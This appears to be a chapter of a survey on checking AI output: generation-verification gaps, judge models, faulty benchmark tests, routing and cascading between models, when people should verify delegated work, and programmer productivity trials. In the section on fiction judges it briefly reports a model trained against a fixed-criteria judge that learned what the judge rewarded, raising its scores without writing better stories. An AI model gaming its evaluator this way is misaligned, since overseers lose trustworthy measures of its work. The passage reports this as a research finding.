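Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as the improvement a verifier makes to a generator's outputs. Let J be average quality, which for questions with right and wrong answers is just accuracy. For a generator G and a verifier V,

gap(G, V) = J(G after selection by V) − J(G).

Selection can discard outputs below some score or give more weight to those with higher scores. The verifier in the earlier example raises accuracy from 0.20 to 0.70, a gap of 0.50. On a single question, discarding rejected answers gives a positive gap if t is greater than f, and a negative gap if t is less than f, meaning the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

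A generator that is already right 99% of the time can improve by only one percentage point. The team therefore also uses a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible and averages the results. In the example, the relative gap is 0.50/0.80, or 0.63.

One study measured how well base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants, could select among their own answers. Each model produced 128 answers per question and gave a verdict on each one. On mathematics problems, selecting answers this way mostly brought no gain in accuracy for the smallest models and a small gain for larger ones. For Qwen2-72B, each of three ways of asking for a verdict improved accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three improved it by 3.65 points.

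The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model, at least for some ways of prompting it. When one model checked another's output, a stronger verifier increased the gap and a stronger generator reduced it, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to detect. A verifier that works well on today's model may therefore do worse on its successor.

### Easy to check in theory

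A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check in principle, since a few lines of code can do it. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them on average, and selecting among its own answers raised this to 25.8%. But the 7-billion-parameter version, which solved 2.1%, did not improve.

The smaller model couldn't check Sudoku grids, even though the task is easy. Song and colleagues suggest that most models are trained on plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku, an explanation they offer after the fact. Complexity theory concerns the best available method of checking, which a language model reading a grid may not carry out. A user can avoid the problem by having a program check the grid.

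### Facts a model can recognise

There was almost no gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of them correctly, and using its own verdicts on its answers raised this by less than a third of a percentage point. None of the Qwen2 models gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues expected this because a model that hasn't learned a fact has no other way to check it.

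Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, with ten wordings of each. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. This gap usually closed with more training. It reopened when the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce an answer sooner than the ability to recognise it.

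The team found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When given a proposed score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%.

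Those figures overstate the gap, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the basketball scores. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, GPT-5.4 scored 68% when checking and 50% when answering.

Another difference between the two studies is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own. A model usually finds its own wrong answers plausible, so it will probably accept them more readily than wrong answers from elsewhere. Selecting among its own answers also can't help if the model never produces the right one. Davidson and colleagues found a gap only for facts the model had seen often enough in training to recognise but not to recall, so the amount of training data matters too.

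They found another problem when they replaced a fact with an updated one. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. For example, a model might correctly name a company's new chief executive and still confirm that the previous one holds the job. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed some signs of this with weekly music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the stated position a week earlier or later.

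### Writing well without judging well

A model can also be worse at checking work than at producing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied between tasks. The models tested are now old, but a user still can't assume that a model that writes good reports can review them well.

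Recent evidence suggests that fiction follows the usual pattern, in which models judge outputs better than they produce them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), two small Qwen3 models each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than ordinary single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model. These results depend on GPT-5.2's judgments, which may differ from a human reader's.

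However, a verifier that helps to choose among stories can stop working when somebody trains a model to satisfy it. The team trained a model with a judge that scored its stories against a fixed list of criteria. The scores climbed steadily because the model learned what the judge rewarded, but its stories were not consistently better than the original model's. In the formula, f therefore depends on which wrong outputs the verifier is given as well as on the verifier itself, and training can produce the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

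Motwani and colleagues did better with a judge that compared pairs of stories and applied a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Since the judge was a frozen copy of the original model, its verdicts must have contained some information about quality.

### Models that write the tests

Many users ask a model to write the tests or the answer key as well as the output. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models that can judge individual answers can also define the full set of acceptable ones.

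In one experiment, a model saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that met the rule. Both methods received an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect selection and falls with each omission or wrong inclusion. Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. Part of the difference came from the answer format, because ticking boxes worked better than writing a list.

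The same models could turn the rule into a short program that selected the words almost perfectly, so their mistakes came from applying the rule to the whole list in one go.

The problem was worse for code. Some models were fairly good at judging whether a solution was correct, but the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions. The tests often checked for requirements that were not in the task description.

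Extra attempts cannot always make up for a low rate of true acceptance, because a faulty test makes the same mistake on every attempt. If a test expects the wrong result for a particular list, every correct sorting function will fail it, and only functions that sort that list wrongly can pass. Resampling until the tests pass would then select a wrong function every time. The formula assumes that t and f are the same for every request, so an average over many test suites can hide this problem.

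Chen and colleagues discarded any test suite that rejected a solution already known to be correct. The remaining suites rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, compared with 58% to 92% before filtering, but only 5% to 39% of the suites remained. The team could save many of the others by running a known correct solution and replacing each wrong expected result with what that solution returned. The corrected suites still caught 94% of wrong solutions, so the models had generated good inputs but wrong expected results. Both methods need a correct solution, which the maker of a benchmark has but a user with a new task usually doesn't.

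Reviewing an answer key doesn't reliably expose what it leaves out, because the reviewer has to think of the missing entries herself. When the team planted errors in keys, models noticed wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as omissions.

These results come from models that wrote the word list or the tests in one attempt, without reasoning first. Reasoning almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1 on the word lists. It helped less reliably with test suites, where an Opus model from Anthropic improved but GPT-5.1 did not.

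### Faults in trusted benchmarks

Tests written by people can have the same faults. SWE-bench is a collection of real programming problems in which a model's code must pass the project's tests. OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct solutions because the tests were too specific, the task description was vague or the result depended on the computer's set-up. In 2024 it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

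In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in the benchmark (27.6%) that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, still had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may account for many of the problems that models still appeared to fail.

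The 82 problems don't set an exact upper limit on the score, because a faulty test can reject some correct solutions and accept others. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the solutions. A model that remembers the official solution may pass because it includes a detail that the test requires but the task description omits. The 59.4% figure comes from problems that o3 often failed, so the rate is probably lower in the rest of the set.

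As with the faulty tasks in τ-bench, tests that reject working code can make agents look overconfident. This may have happened in the experiment where agents estimated their chances of success during long programming tasks, because it used 499 of these problems.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. It has since audited that one too, using a system that looks for flaws in the tasks and in models' failed attempts. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As pass rates rise, faulty tests account for a larger share of the remaining failures. If, hypothetically, 10% of the tasks rejected every working solution, they would have caused about one in eight failures at the start of that period and half at the end.

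### Judge models on difficult work

A judge model tends to be least reliable where a user most needs it. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Krumdick and colleagues in which judge models ranked answers wrongly on questions they could not solve themselves, unless they had a reference answer from a person. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch.

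Judge models can also be too generous. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common rating was 10. A generous judge can still be useful if it rates wrong answers lower than right ones, but a user who treats every 9 as a pass will accept many wrong answers.

People can estimate a judge model's error rates by checking a sample of its verdicts, though this may save less work than they hope. Hsu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is about as accurate as the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. These findings come from work up to 2025. Judge models have improved since then, but so have the models they evaluate.

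### People who check with a model's help

Zhou and colleagues' survey participants often failed to notice wrong answers, but they had no help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether two simple kinds of help make people better reviewers. Their participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In one study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers each, giving a probability for each answer before and after talking to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers, which might make them less inclined to accept whichever answer it favoured. This improved their accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

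Reviewing answers is useful only if it leaves more of them right than accepting them all would. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, of which 75 are right. She corrects 10 of the 25 wrong answers but changes 12 of the right ones to wrong ones. She ends up with 73 right answers, two fewer than if she had accepted them all. When most answers are right, even a small tendency to reject right ones can cancel the benefit of catching errors.

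In the other study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. In both groups, people became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests that they gave more weight to evidence that agreed with the answer. A reviewer's growing confidence in an answer is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

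In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works well while people know things that the model doesn't, but it will help less as models improve. It also doesn't require anyone to detect a mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

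Both of the new studies used a 2023 model and people without specialist knowledge. Experts might catch more of that model's errors, and a current model would make fewer.

### An interval for the quality of an output

A single verdict of right or wrong leaves out a lot about the quality of a summary or translation. Hsu and colleagues' benchmark instead requires a score between 0 and 1 and a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. If a user needs a score of at least 0.7, an estimate of 0.8 is enough when the range is 0.78 to 0.82, but not when it is 0.6 to 1.

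In most of the tasks, the true score comes from comparing the output with a reference answer. The predictor sees only the request and the output, as a user would. The more successful of the two methods works as follows:

1. Have the model produce three outputs for the same request.
2. Measure how much they agree with one another. (A variant asks the model how confident it is.)
3. Use a random forest, trained on earlier outputs with known scores, to turn that measurement into an estimate and a range.

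The other method shows a judge model between 4 and 16 scored examples and asks it for the estimate and the range directly.

Llama 3.2 11B both produced the outputs and judged them. Across 11 datasets, the typical error was about 0.22 for the judge and about 0.15 for the random forest. The judge's estimates had almost no correlation with the true scores on most measures. A stronger model might have judged better.

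A small error does not always show that a predictor is good. On some measures of summary quality, nearly all outputs have similar scores, so a predictor can come close by always giving the average. On a fact-checking dataset, the choice of agreement measure made a clear difference, with an error of 0.21 for the best measure and 0.33 for the least useful one.

The ranges were usually too narrow. Ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time with the best measure of agreement, about 44% with the judge, and less than 20% with the model's stated confidence. A user who took the lower end of such a range as the worst likely case would often be wrong. Replacing the random forest with another method made the ranges more realistic but worsened other results.

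Measures of agreement give all three outputs for a request the same score, so a predictor that uses only this score can't identify the best one. Like an assessor, it estimates how well the model handles the request, but the user has to pay for three outputs first.

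## Deciding before or after the answer exists

Many companies can use a cheap model that handles most prompts and an expensive one that handles nearly all of them. They can choose between the two before or after an answer exists. In routing, a program predicts how well each model would answer a prompt, then sends the prompt to one of them. In cascading, the cheap model answers first, a judge evaluates the answer, and the prompt goes to the expensive model only if the judge rejects it. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* that commercial systems often combine the two. Routing depends on prediction and cascading on evaluation, so comparing their costs and results shows how useful prediction and evaluation each are.

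### A thousand prompts

Suppose a company has 1,000 prompts (the numbers are invented). A small model costs 1 unit per prompt and would answer 700 of them correctly. A large model costs 10 units per prompt and correctly answers 90% of the prompts it receives.

A free router sends the large model 80% of the prompts that the small model would fail, and 20% of those it would get right. The large model therefore receives 240 + 140 = 380 prompts and gets 342 right. The small model gets 560 of the other 620 right, for a total of 902 correct answers.

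In a cascade, the small model answers all 1,000 prompts. A judge that costs 0.5 per answer rejects 95% of the wrong answers (285) and 5% of the right ones (35), so 320 prompts go to the large model, which gets 288 right. With the small model's 665 accepted right answers, the cascade gets 953 prompts right.

| Strategy | Cost | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model for everything | 1,000 | 700 |
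| Large model for everything | 10,000 | 900 |
| Large model for a random 38% | 4,420 | 776 |
| Router | 4,420 | 902 |
| Cascade, judge costs 0.5 | 4,700 | 953 |
| Cascade, judge costs 3 | 7,200 | 953 |
| Cascade, judge costs 0.5 but is no more accurate than the router | 5,300 | 902 |

With the cheap judge, the cascade gets 51 more right answers than the router for an extra 280, or about 5.5 each. With the judge that costs 3, each extra right answer costs about 55. If the judge is no more accurate than the router, the cascade gains nothing and costs 880 more, because the company pays 500 for judging and 380 for small-model answers that it throws away.

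Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, argue that cascading is by definition less optimal than routing because some prompts need several answers. That is true when the router and the judge are equally accurate, but a judge that is more accurate than the router can be worth the extra answers. They are right that cascading causes delay, since a user whose prompt goes on to the large model has to wait for both models and the judge.

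The cascade beats the large model alone because it keeps many right answers from the small model on prompts the large model would have got wrong. How often this happens depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the large model is right on 95% of the prompts the small one gets right but only 60% of the others, the large model alone gets 845 right, the cascade 869 and the router 837.

The best prompts to pass to the large model are those it would answer much better than the small model. These aren't always the prompts the small model is most likely to fail, because a prompt that neither model can solve isn't worth the money. Moslem and Kelleher describe RouteLMT, a translation router from 2026 that uses the small translator's activations on the prompt to predict how much better the large model's translation would be.

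Training such a router requires results from several models on the same prompts, but a company's records usually contain only the answer from the model that handled each prompt. The prompts each model received were also not a random sample. Moslem and Kelleher cite work by Tsiourvas and colleagues on correcting for this.

### The best rule for each strategy

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2025), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derived the best way to spend a given budget. Let q̂_i(x) be the estimated quality of model i's answer to prompt x, and ĉ_i(x) its estimated cost. The best router chooses the model with the highest value of

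q̂_i(x) − λ ĉ_i(x),

where λ is the amount of quality the user would give up to save one unit of cost. A tighter budget means a higher λ. If several models tie, the router picks randomly between the cheapest and the most expensive of them, with odds that use up the budget exactly.

A cascade updates its estimates after each answer, then compares stopping with running one or more further models. The cost of a sequence of models is the sum of their costs. The sequence's quality is the expected quality of its best answer, E[max(q̂_1, …, q̂_i)], because a poor answer does no harm if a later one is good. This assumes that the judge can identify the better answer.

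In one of their examples, the small model gives a very long answer with a stated confidence of 30%, so its estimated quality is 0.3. That answer cost 1, and the large model would cost another 2 and raise the quality to 0.6. If λ is 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade continues. If λ is 1, stopping scores −0.7 and continuing scores −2.4, so it stops.

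Earlier cascades followed a simpler rule and stopped once the estimated quality of the answer passed a threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal only under three conditions: each model costs the same on every prompt, the forecast for each model that has yet to run is the same on every prompt, and the latest model's answer is as good as the best so far. The example with 1,000 prompts was built to meet these conditions. In other cases, a cascade that uses a threshold will send prompts to the large model regardless of whether the large model is likely to answer them well.

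They also combined the two strategies in a method called cascade routing. After each answer, the program can stop or run any model it has not yet tried. It can therefore skip the small model if it predicts a poor answer from it, and still run another model if the large model's answer is poor. With 11 models there are up to 2,048 combinations, but the program can rule out many of them. If including a model lowers a set's score, no larger set that contains that whole set is worth running.

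Suppose the company's router can also pick out 200 prompts that the small model is almost certain to fail, and the small model would in fact fail 190 of them. Sending those straight to the large model and using the cascade for the other 800 costs 4,590 and gives about 961 right answers, slightly better than the cascade alone on both counts. Using the original router before the judge would cost 5,580 and give about 951 right answers, which is worse than the cascade alone, because the router sends the large model 140 prompts that the small one would have answered correctly. A forecast therefore helps a cascade most when it is nearly certain.

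### Varying the accuracy of the estimates

These rules are optimal only if the estimates are accurate. To test how much accuracy matters, Dekoninck and colleagues used RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 models to questions from seven benchmarks. They simulated estimates by adding random noise to each answer's true quality and cost, with separate amounts for estimates made before and after the answer. The table gives the average quality over a range of budgets when all 11 models were available.

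| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the prompt | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Cascade with a threshold | 84.5 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Optimal cascade | 84.5 | 75.1 | 70.3 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

With very noisy estimates, both cascades did slightly worse than a strategy that ignores the prompt. When the team varied the two kinds of noise separately, routing was affected most by errors in the estimates made before an answer existed, and cascading by errors in those made afterwards. Cascade routing performed best throughout, beating routing by up to 12% and cascading by up to 8%.

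The experiment favors routing because its "advance" estimates were the recorded results with noise added. When the noise was small, the estimates nearly revealed how a particular run had ended, including the effect of the random draws. A real forecaster can at best know the model's success rate on the prompt.

Two further tests were close to the best case for cascading and for routing, respectively. On SWE-Bench, the collection of real programming problems, the team assumed that a user could run the official tests on every solution. With ten models, the optimal cascade scored 53.2, while routing scored 40.5, the same as mixing models regardless of the problem. The other test paired models specialised in mathematics with models specialised in code, and the estimator was given the benchmark each question came from. In that test, routing scored 58.2 and the optimal cascade scored 52.6.

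Ordinary users are in neither position. They don't have the official tests for a new programming problem, and model-written tests often reject correct solutions. Predicting which mathematics questions a model will fail is also much harder than telling a mathematics question from a coding question.

The threshold cascade scored only 38.5 on SWE-Bench, even with perfect tests. Since a solution either passes or fails, the threshold can only accept every solution or require a pass. Requiring a pass wastes money running every model on problems that none of them can solve.

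On benchmarks with no accurate estimator, the team estimated quality from the probabilities that models gave their own tokens, and cascade routing beat the other strategies by at most 1.2 points. Asking a model for its confidence may work no better. Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which using stated confidence to decide when to call a larger model did, at best, about as well as deciding at random.

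Large savings are still possible when models' prices differ enough. The 2023 paper on FrugalGPT, an early cascade, reported cost savings of 59% to 98% with accuracy similar to that of larger models such as GPT-4. The most expensive of its 12 models cost 150 times as much as the cheapest. According to Varangot-Reille and colleagues, later methods often did better than FrugalGPT.

### Better estimates and better decisions

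A more accurate estimate can lead to a worse decision. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *RLCascadeRouter* with a choice between two actions. Suppose continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. Estimates of −0.10 for continuing and 0 for stopping have a squared error of 0.04 but lead to the wrong choice, stopping. Estimates of 0.25 and 0.15 have a larger squared error, 0.045, but lead to the right choice. Only errors that reverse the order of the options affect the decision. For the same reason, the forecaster with the lowest Brier score may not be the most useful for a particular choice.

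Huang and colleagues therefore trained a program to choose actions directly, rewarding it for good final answers and low costs. It could call up to three of 13 models from 2025. With cost ignored, it averaged 68.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 65.1% for GPT-5 alone and 67.8% for the best competing router, but it cost more than either. A cheaper version scored 67.3% at about two-thirds of GPT-5's cost.

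The evidence that this works better than estimating quality is modest. When the team replaced the learned stopping rule with a quality estimate and a threshold, the score fell by 1.1 points in the version that ignored cost, but the cost fell by a quarter. In the version that weighted quality and cost equally, the score fell by 0.7 points and the cost hardly changed. The team did not test their program against Dekoninck and colleagues' complete method. The program also had access to the name of the benchmark each prompt came from, which users' prompts don't reveal.

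With 80% of the weight on cost, both versions always stopped after one model, so the cascade worked as a router. When the budget is too tight for a second answer, the system has to choose a model based on the forecast.

### When a person should check

A person who delegates to a single model faces a similar choice about checking. Let p be the probability that an output is right, L the loss from an error she doesn't notice, and d her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs she catches. Checking pays when

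(1 − p)dL

exceeds the cost of the check. If L is 100 and d is 0.8, a check is worth 8 at p = 0.9 and 0.8 at p = 0.99. A check that costs 5 therefore pays for the less reliable model and not for the other.

The rule assumes that she loses nothing by fixing the errors she finds, and that she never rejects a correct output. Suppose she wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and loses 10 with each false alarm. At p = 0.99, she loses about 0.5 per check to false alarms, more than half of the 0.8 that checking is worth.

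With a forecast for each output, a user can check only the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose she has 100 outputs with an average success rate of 90%, each error costs 80, and each check costs 5. If she knows only the average, she checks everything, spending 500 to prevent losses of 800. If forecasts show that 80 of the outputs have a 99% chance of being right and the other 20 have a 54% chance, she checks only those 20, spending 100 to prevent losses of 736. Her net gain rises from 300 to 636. If each check cost 10, a user who knew only the average would check nothing, but checking the 20 riskier outputs would still give a net gain of 536.

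These gains depend on outputs differing in their chance of being right, and would vanish if every output had the same 90% chance. The forecasts also have to be calibrated. In this example, checking is worthwhile when the probability of success is below 93.75%, so a forecaster who gives 97% to outputs that are right 90% of the time would lead her to skip checks worth 8 each.

If the risky outputs are also hard to judge, checking may not be worthwhile. With a detection rate of 0.1 on the 20 risky outputs, a check would be worth 4.6, less than its cost of 5. She may then be better off doing those tasks herself.

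*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) analyses the choice between working manually, delegating without checking, and delegating with checking. In an invented example, a person who would make no mistakes herself gains 6 points by delegating a task. Checking the result loses her 3 points and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses loses her 100. The table gives her expected gain over doing the task herself.

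| Chance of success | Delegate, no check | Delegate and check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −14 | −1 | Do it herself |
| 90% | −4 | 1 | Delegate and check |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | Delegate and check |
| 99% | 5 | 2.8 | Delegate, no check |

At 90%, delegation is worthwhile only because she can check. At 95%, it would be worthwhile even without checking, and checking adds to the gain. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* derives conditions for both cases.

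### Errors that cannot be undone

Finding an error prevents a loss only if there is still time to act. If an agent has already sent a confidential file to the wrong person, checking its work afterwards may recover nothing, however high the detection rate. The user can still learn something from the check about future tasks, but she has to decide whether to delegate this one based on a forecast. Delegating is worthwhile only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the agent succeeds and L is the loss if it fails. When L is 100, the expected loss is 10 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 0.99.

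The forecast has to be more precise when the potential loss is larger. If L is 10,000, the expected loss is 100 at a success rate of 99% and 10 at 99.9%. Even a hundred test runs without a failure would be consistent with either rate.

Often she can separate the output from the action. If the agent only drafts the message, she can evaluate the finished output, including the recipient and the attachment, before sending it, while the harm is still avoidable. With L = 100 and a detection rate of 0.8, this check reduces the expected loss at p = 0.9 from 10 to 2. If an agent takes too many actions for her to approve each one, she again needs forecasts to decide which ones to hold for approval.

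### A model that is good at some tasks and bad at similar ones

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, analyses how much it is worth to know where a language model is reliable. His economic model makes these assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together.
- The correct answer to each task is a number that changes along the line like a random walk.
- The language model knows the answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, and fills the gaps with straight lines.

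For a task x in a gap between known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). The error is zero at a and b and largest midway between them. Using the language model has a benefit of 1 − error/q, where q is the tolerance for error, and not using it has a benefit of 0. The tolerance is lower when mistakes are serious or hard to check.

Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so the average gap a user encounters is longer than the simple average of all the gaps. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge with one span of 2 metres and another of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk is on the longer one, so the span beneath the walker averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. If points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a task averages 2/λ.

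Gans calls a user "blind" if she doesn't know where the gaps are and must use the language model for everything or nothing. She should use it for everything if R = 3λq is at least 1. A "calibrated" user knows the expected error on each task and delegates only where it is below q. The table gives the average benefit per task, calculated from Gans's formulas, on a scale where an error-free answer has a benefit of 1.

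| R | Blind user | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (doesn't use the model) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Local knowledge is most useful around R = 1, where using the language model for everything only just breaks even. It adds little once the model is reliable enough to use for everything.

Local knowledge never hurts as long as it is accurate and free, because the user can always ignore it. This doesn't depend on the random walk or the scattered points, but the doubling of the average gap does depend on the random scattering. If the known points were evenly spaced, tasks would lie in gaps of average length, and a blind user could start using the language model at R = 0.5.

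Gans also concludes that language models stay just as uneven, in relative terms, as they grow, because he assumes that growth adds points at random. Developers can instead target weak areas, and Gans shows that a new point helps users most in the middle of the longest gap. His claim that benchmarks overstate reliability assumes that they give long and short gaps equal weight. A benchmark of deliberately hard questions could understate reliability.

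He then adds a reasoning mode that costs extra and reduces the error, especially on tasks where the error is large. Suppose q is 1, reasoning costs 0.2, and it supplies an independent estimate with an error variance of 1. By his formulas, a calibrated user should choose the fast mode when its expected error is below 0.56, reasoning when that error is between 0.56 and 4, and neither mode when it is above 4. Like a router, she chooses before there is an answer to evaluate.

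Users have to learn from experience where a language model is reliable. Gans finds that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Learning can also stop altogether in what Gans calls an abstention trap, where someone who avoids the tasks that went badly may never notice that a later version can do them.

Occasional trials can show her whether a new version can do the tasks she avoids. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trying ten of these tasks would waste effort worth 20 if the trials fail. If there is a 20% chance that the new version can do such tasks, and this would save her 3 on each of 50 later tasks, the expected saving is 30, so the trials are worth making.

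### Losing skill through delegation

Delegating a task also means not practising it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks she delegates, s, both between 0 and 1. The AI system has a fixed skill, θ_a, and the loss on any task is (1 − skill)². The equations are

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − s)(1 − θ) − Δsθ]

ds/dt = κs(1 − s)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

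Doing tasks herself raises her skill, and delegating lowers it at a rate that depends on Δ. She delegates more when the system outperforms her and less when it does worse. The constant κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

If she always delegated the same share of tasks, her skill would settle at a fixed level regardless of where it started. With Δ = 2, that level is 0.82 if she delegates 10% and 0.33 if she delegates half.

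When the share of tasks she delegates changes in response to results, she ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything. For example, when she and the system both start with a skill of 0.5 and Δ is 2, she reaches full skill if she initially delegates less than a third of her tasks, and loses all her skill if she initially delegates more.

A better system makes a person more likely to lose her skill. Someone with a skill of 0.8 who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks will reach full skill if the system's skill is 0.5, but will lose all her skill if the system's skill is also 0.8.

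Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone less skilled than the system gets better results at first by delegating, but eventually gets worse results than if she had never delegated. This result depends on their assumption that practice leads everyone to perfect skill, which no imperfect system can match. If she could never become as skilled as the system, delegating could permanently give her better results, although she would still lose her skill.

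Huang and Vishnoi also assume that she looks only at current results when deciding how much to delegate, that she learns nothing from delegated work, and that unused skill declines to zero. In a variation where she learns from the system's outputs, she keeps some skill even if she delegates everything. The proofs cover only the equations above. The evidence for most of the variations comes from simulations and partial analysis. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns, not as a fit to real people.

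In their model, a person chooses how much to delegate but not which tasks, so the system's uneven reliability matters only through its average loss. Someone who knew how reliable the system was on each task, as Gans's calibrated user does, would keep the tasks it does badly and continue to practise them.

The equations leave out checking, which often takes the same skill as doing the work. Suppose delegation lowers the share of errors a person catches from 0.8 to 0.4. At p = 0.9 and L = 100, the value of a check then falls from 8 to 4. If the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 5, checking is no longer worthwhile, even though the system makes as many mistakes as before.

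## Delegated work in practice

The calculations about when to delegate assume that a user knows how much effort a language model saves her. In practice she has to estimate this, and experienced programmers have misjudged it both before and after using AI.

### What programmers thought AI saved them

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers took part, with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects in the study. They listed real tasks from their projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running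 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' own forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

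The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, and finishing the work hardly corrected this. A programmer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Testing the finished code can reveal bugs but doesn't show how much time AI saved her.

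Screen recordings show that when programmers could use AI, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. For the 119 minutes in the table, review and clean-up would be about 11 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned when these programmers could use AI, so the result is good evidence that the tools of early 2025 slowed them down. We can infer little from it about people who are new to a project or starting a small one. Becker and colleagues found signs that the programmers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects both contributed to the slowdown. They also cite two experiments on artificial tasks in which AI sped programmers up by 21% and 56%. In the second, people wrote a basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Easier checking may explain part of the difference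 between the slowdown and these speedups, though the tasks also differed in size and in how closely they resembled the models' training data.

### A second trial

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

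METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

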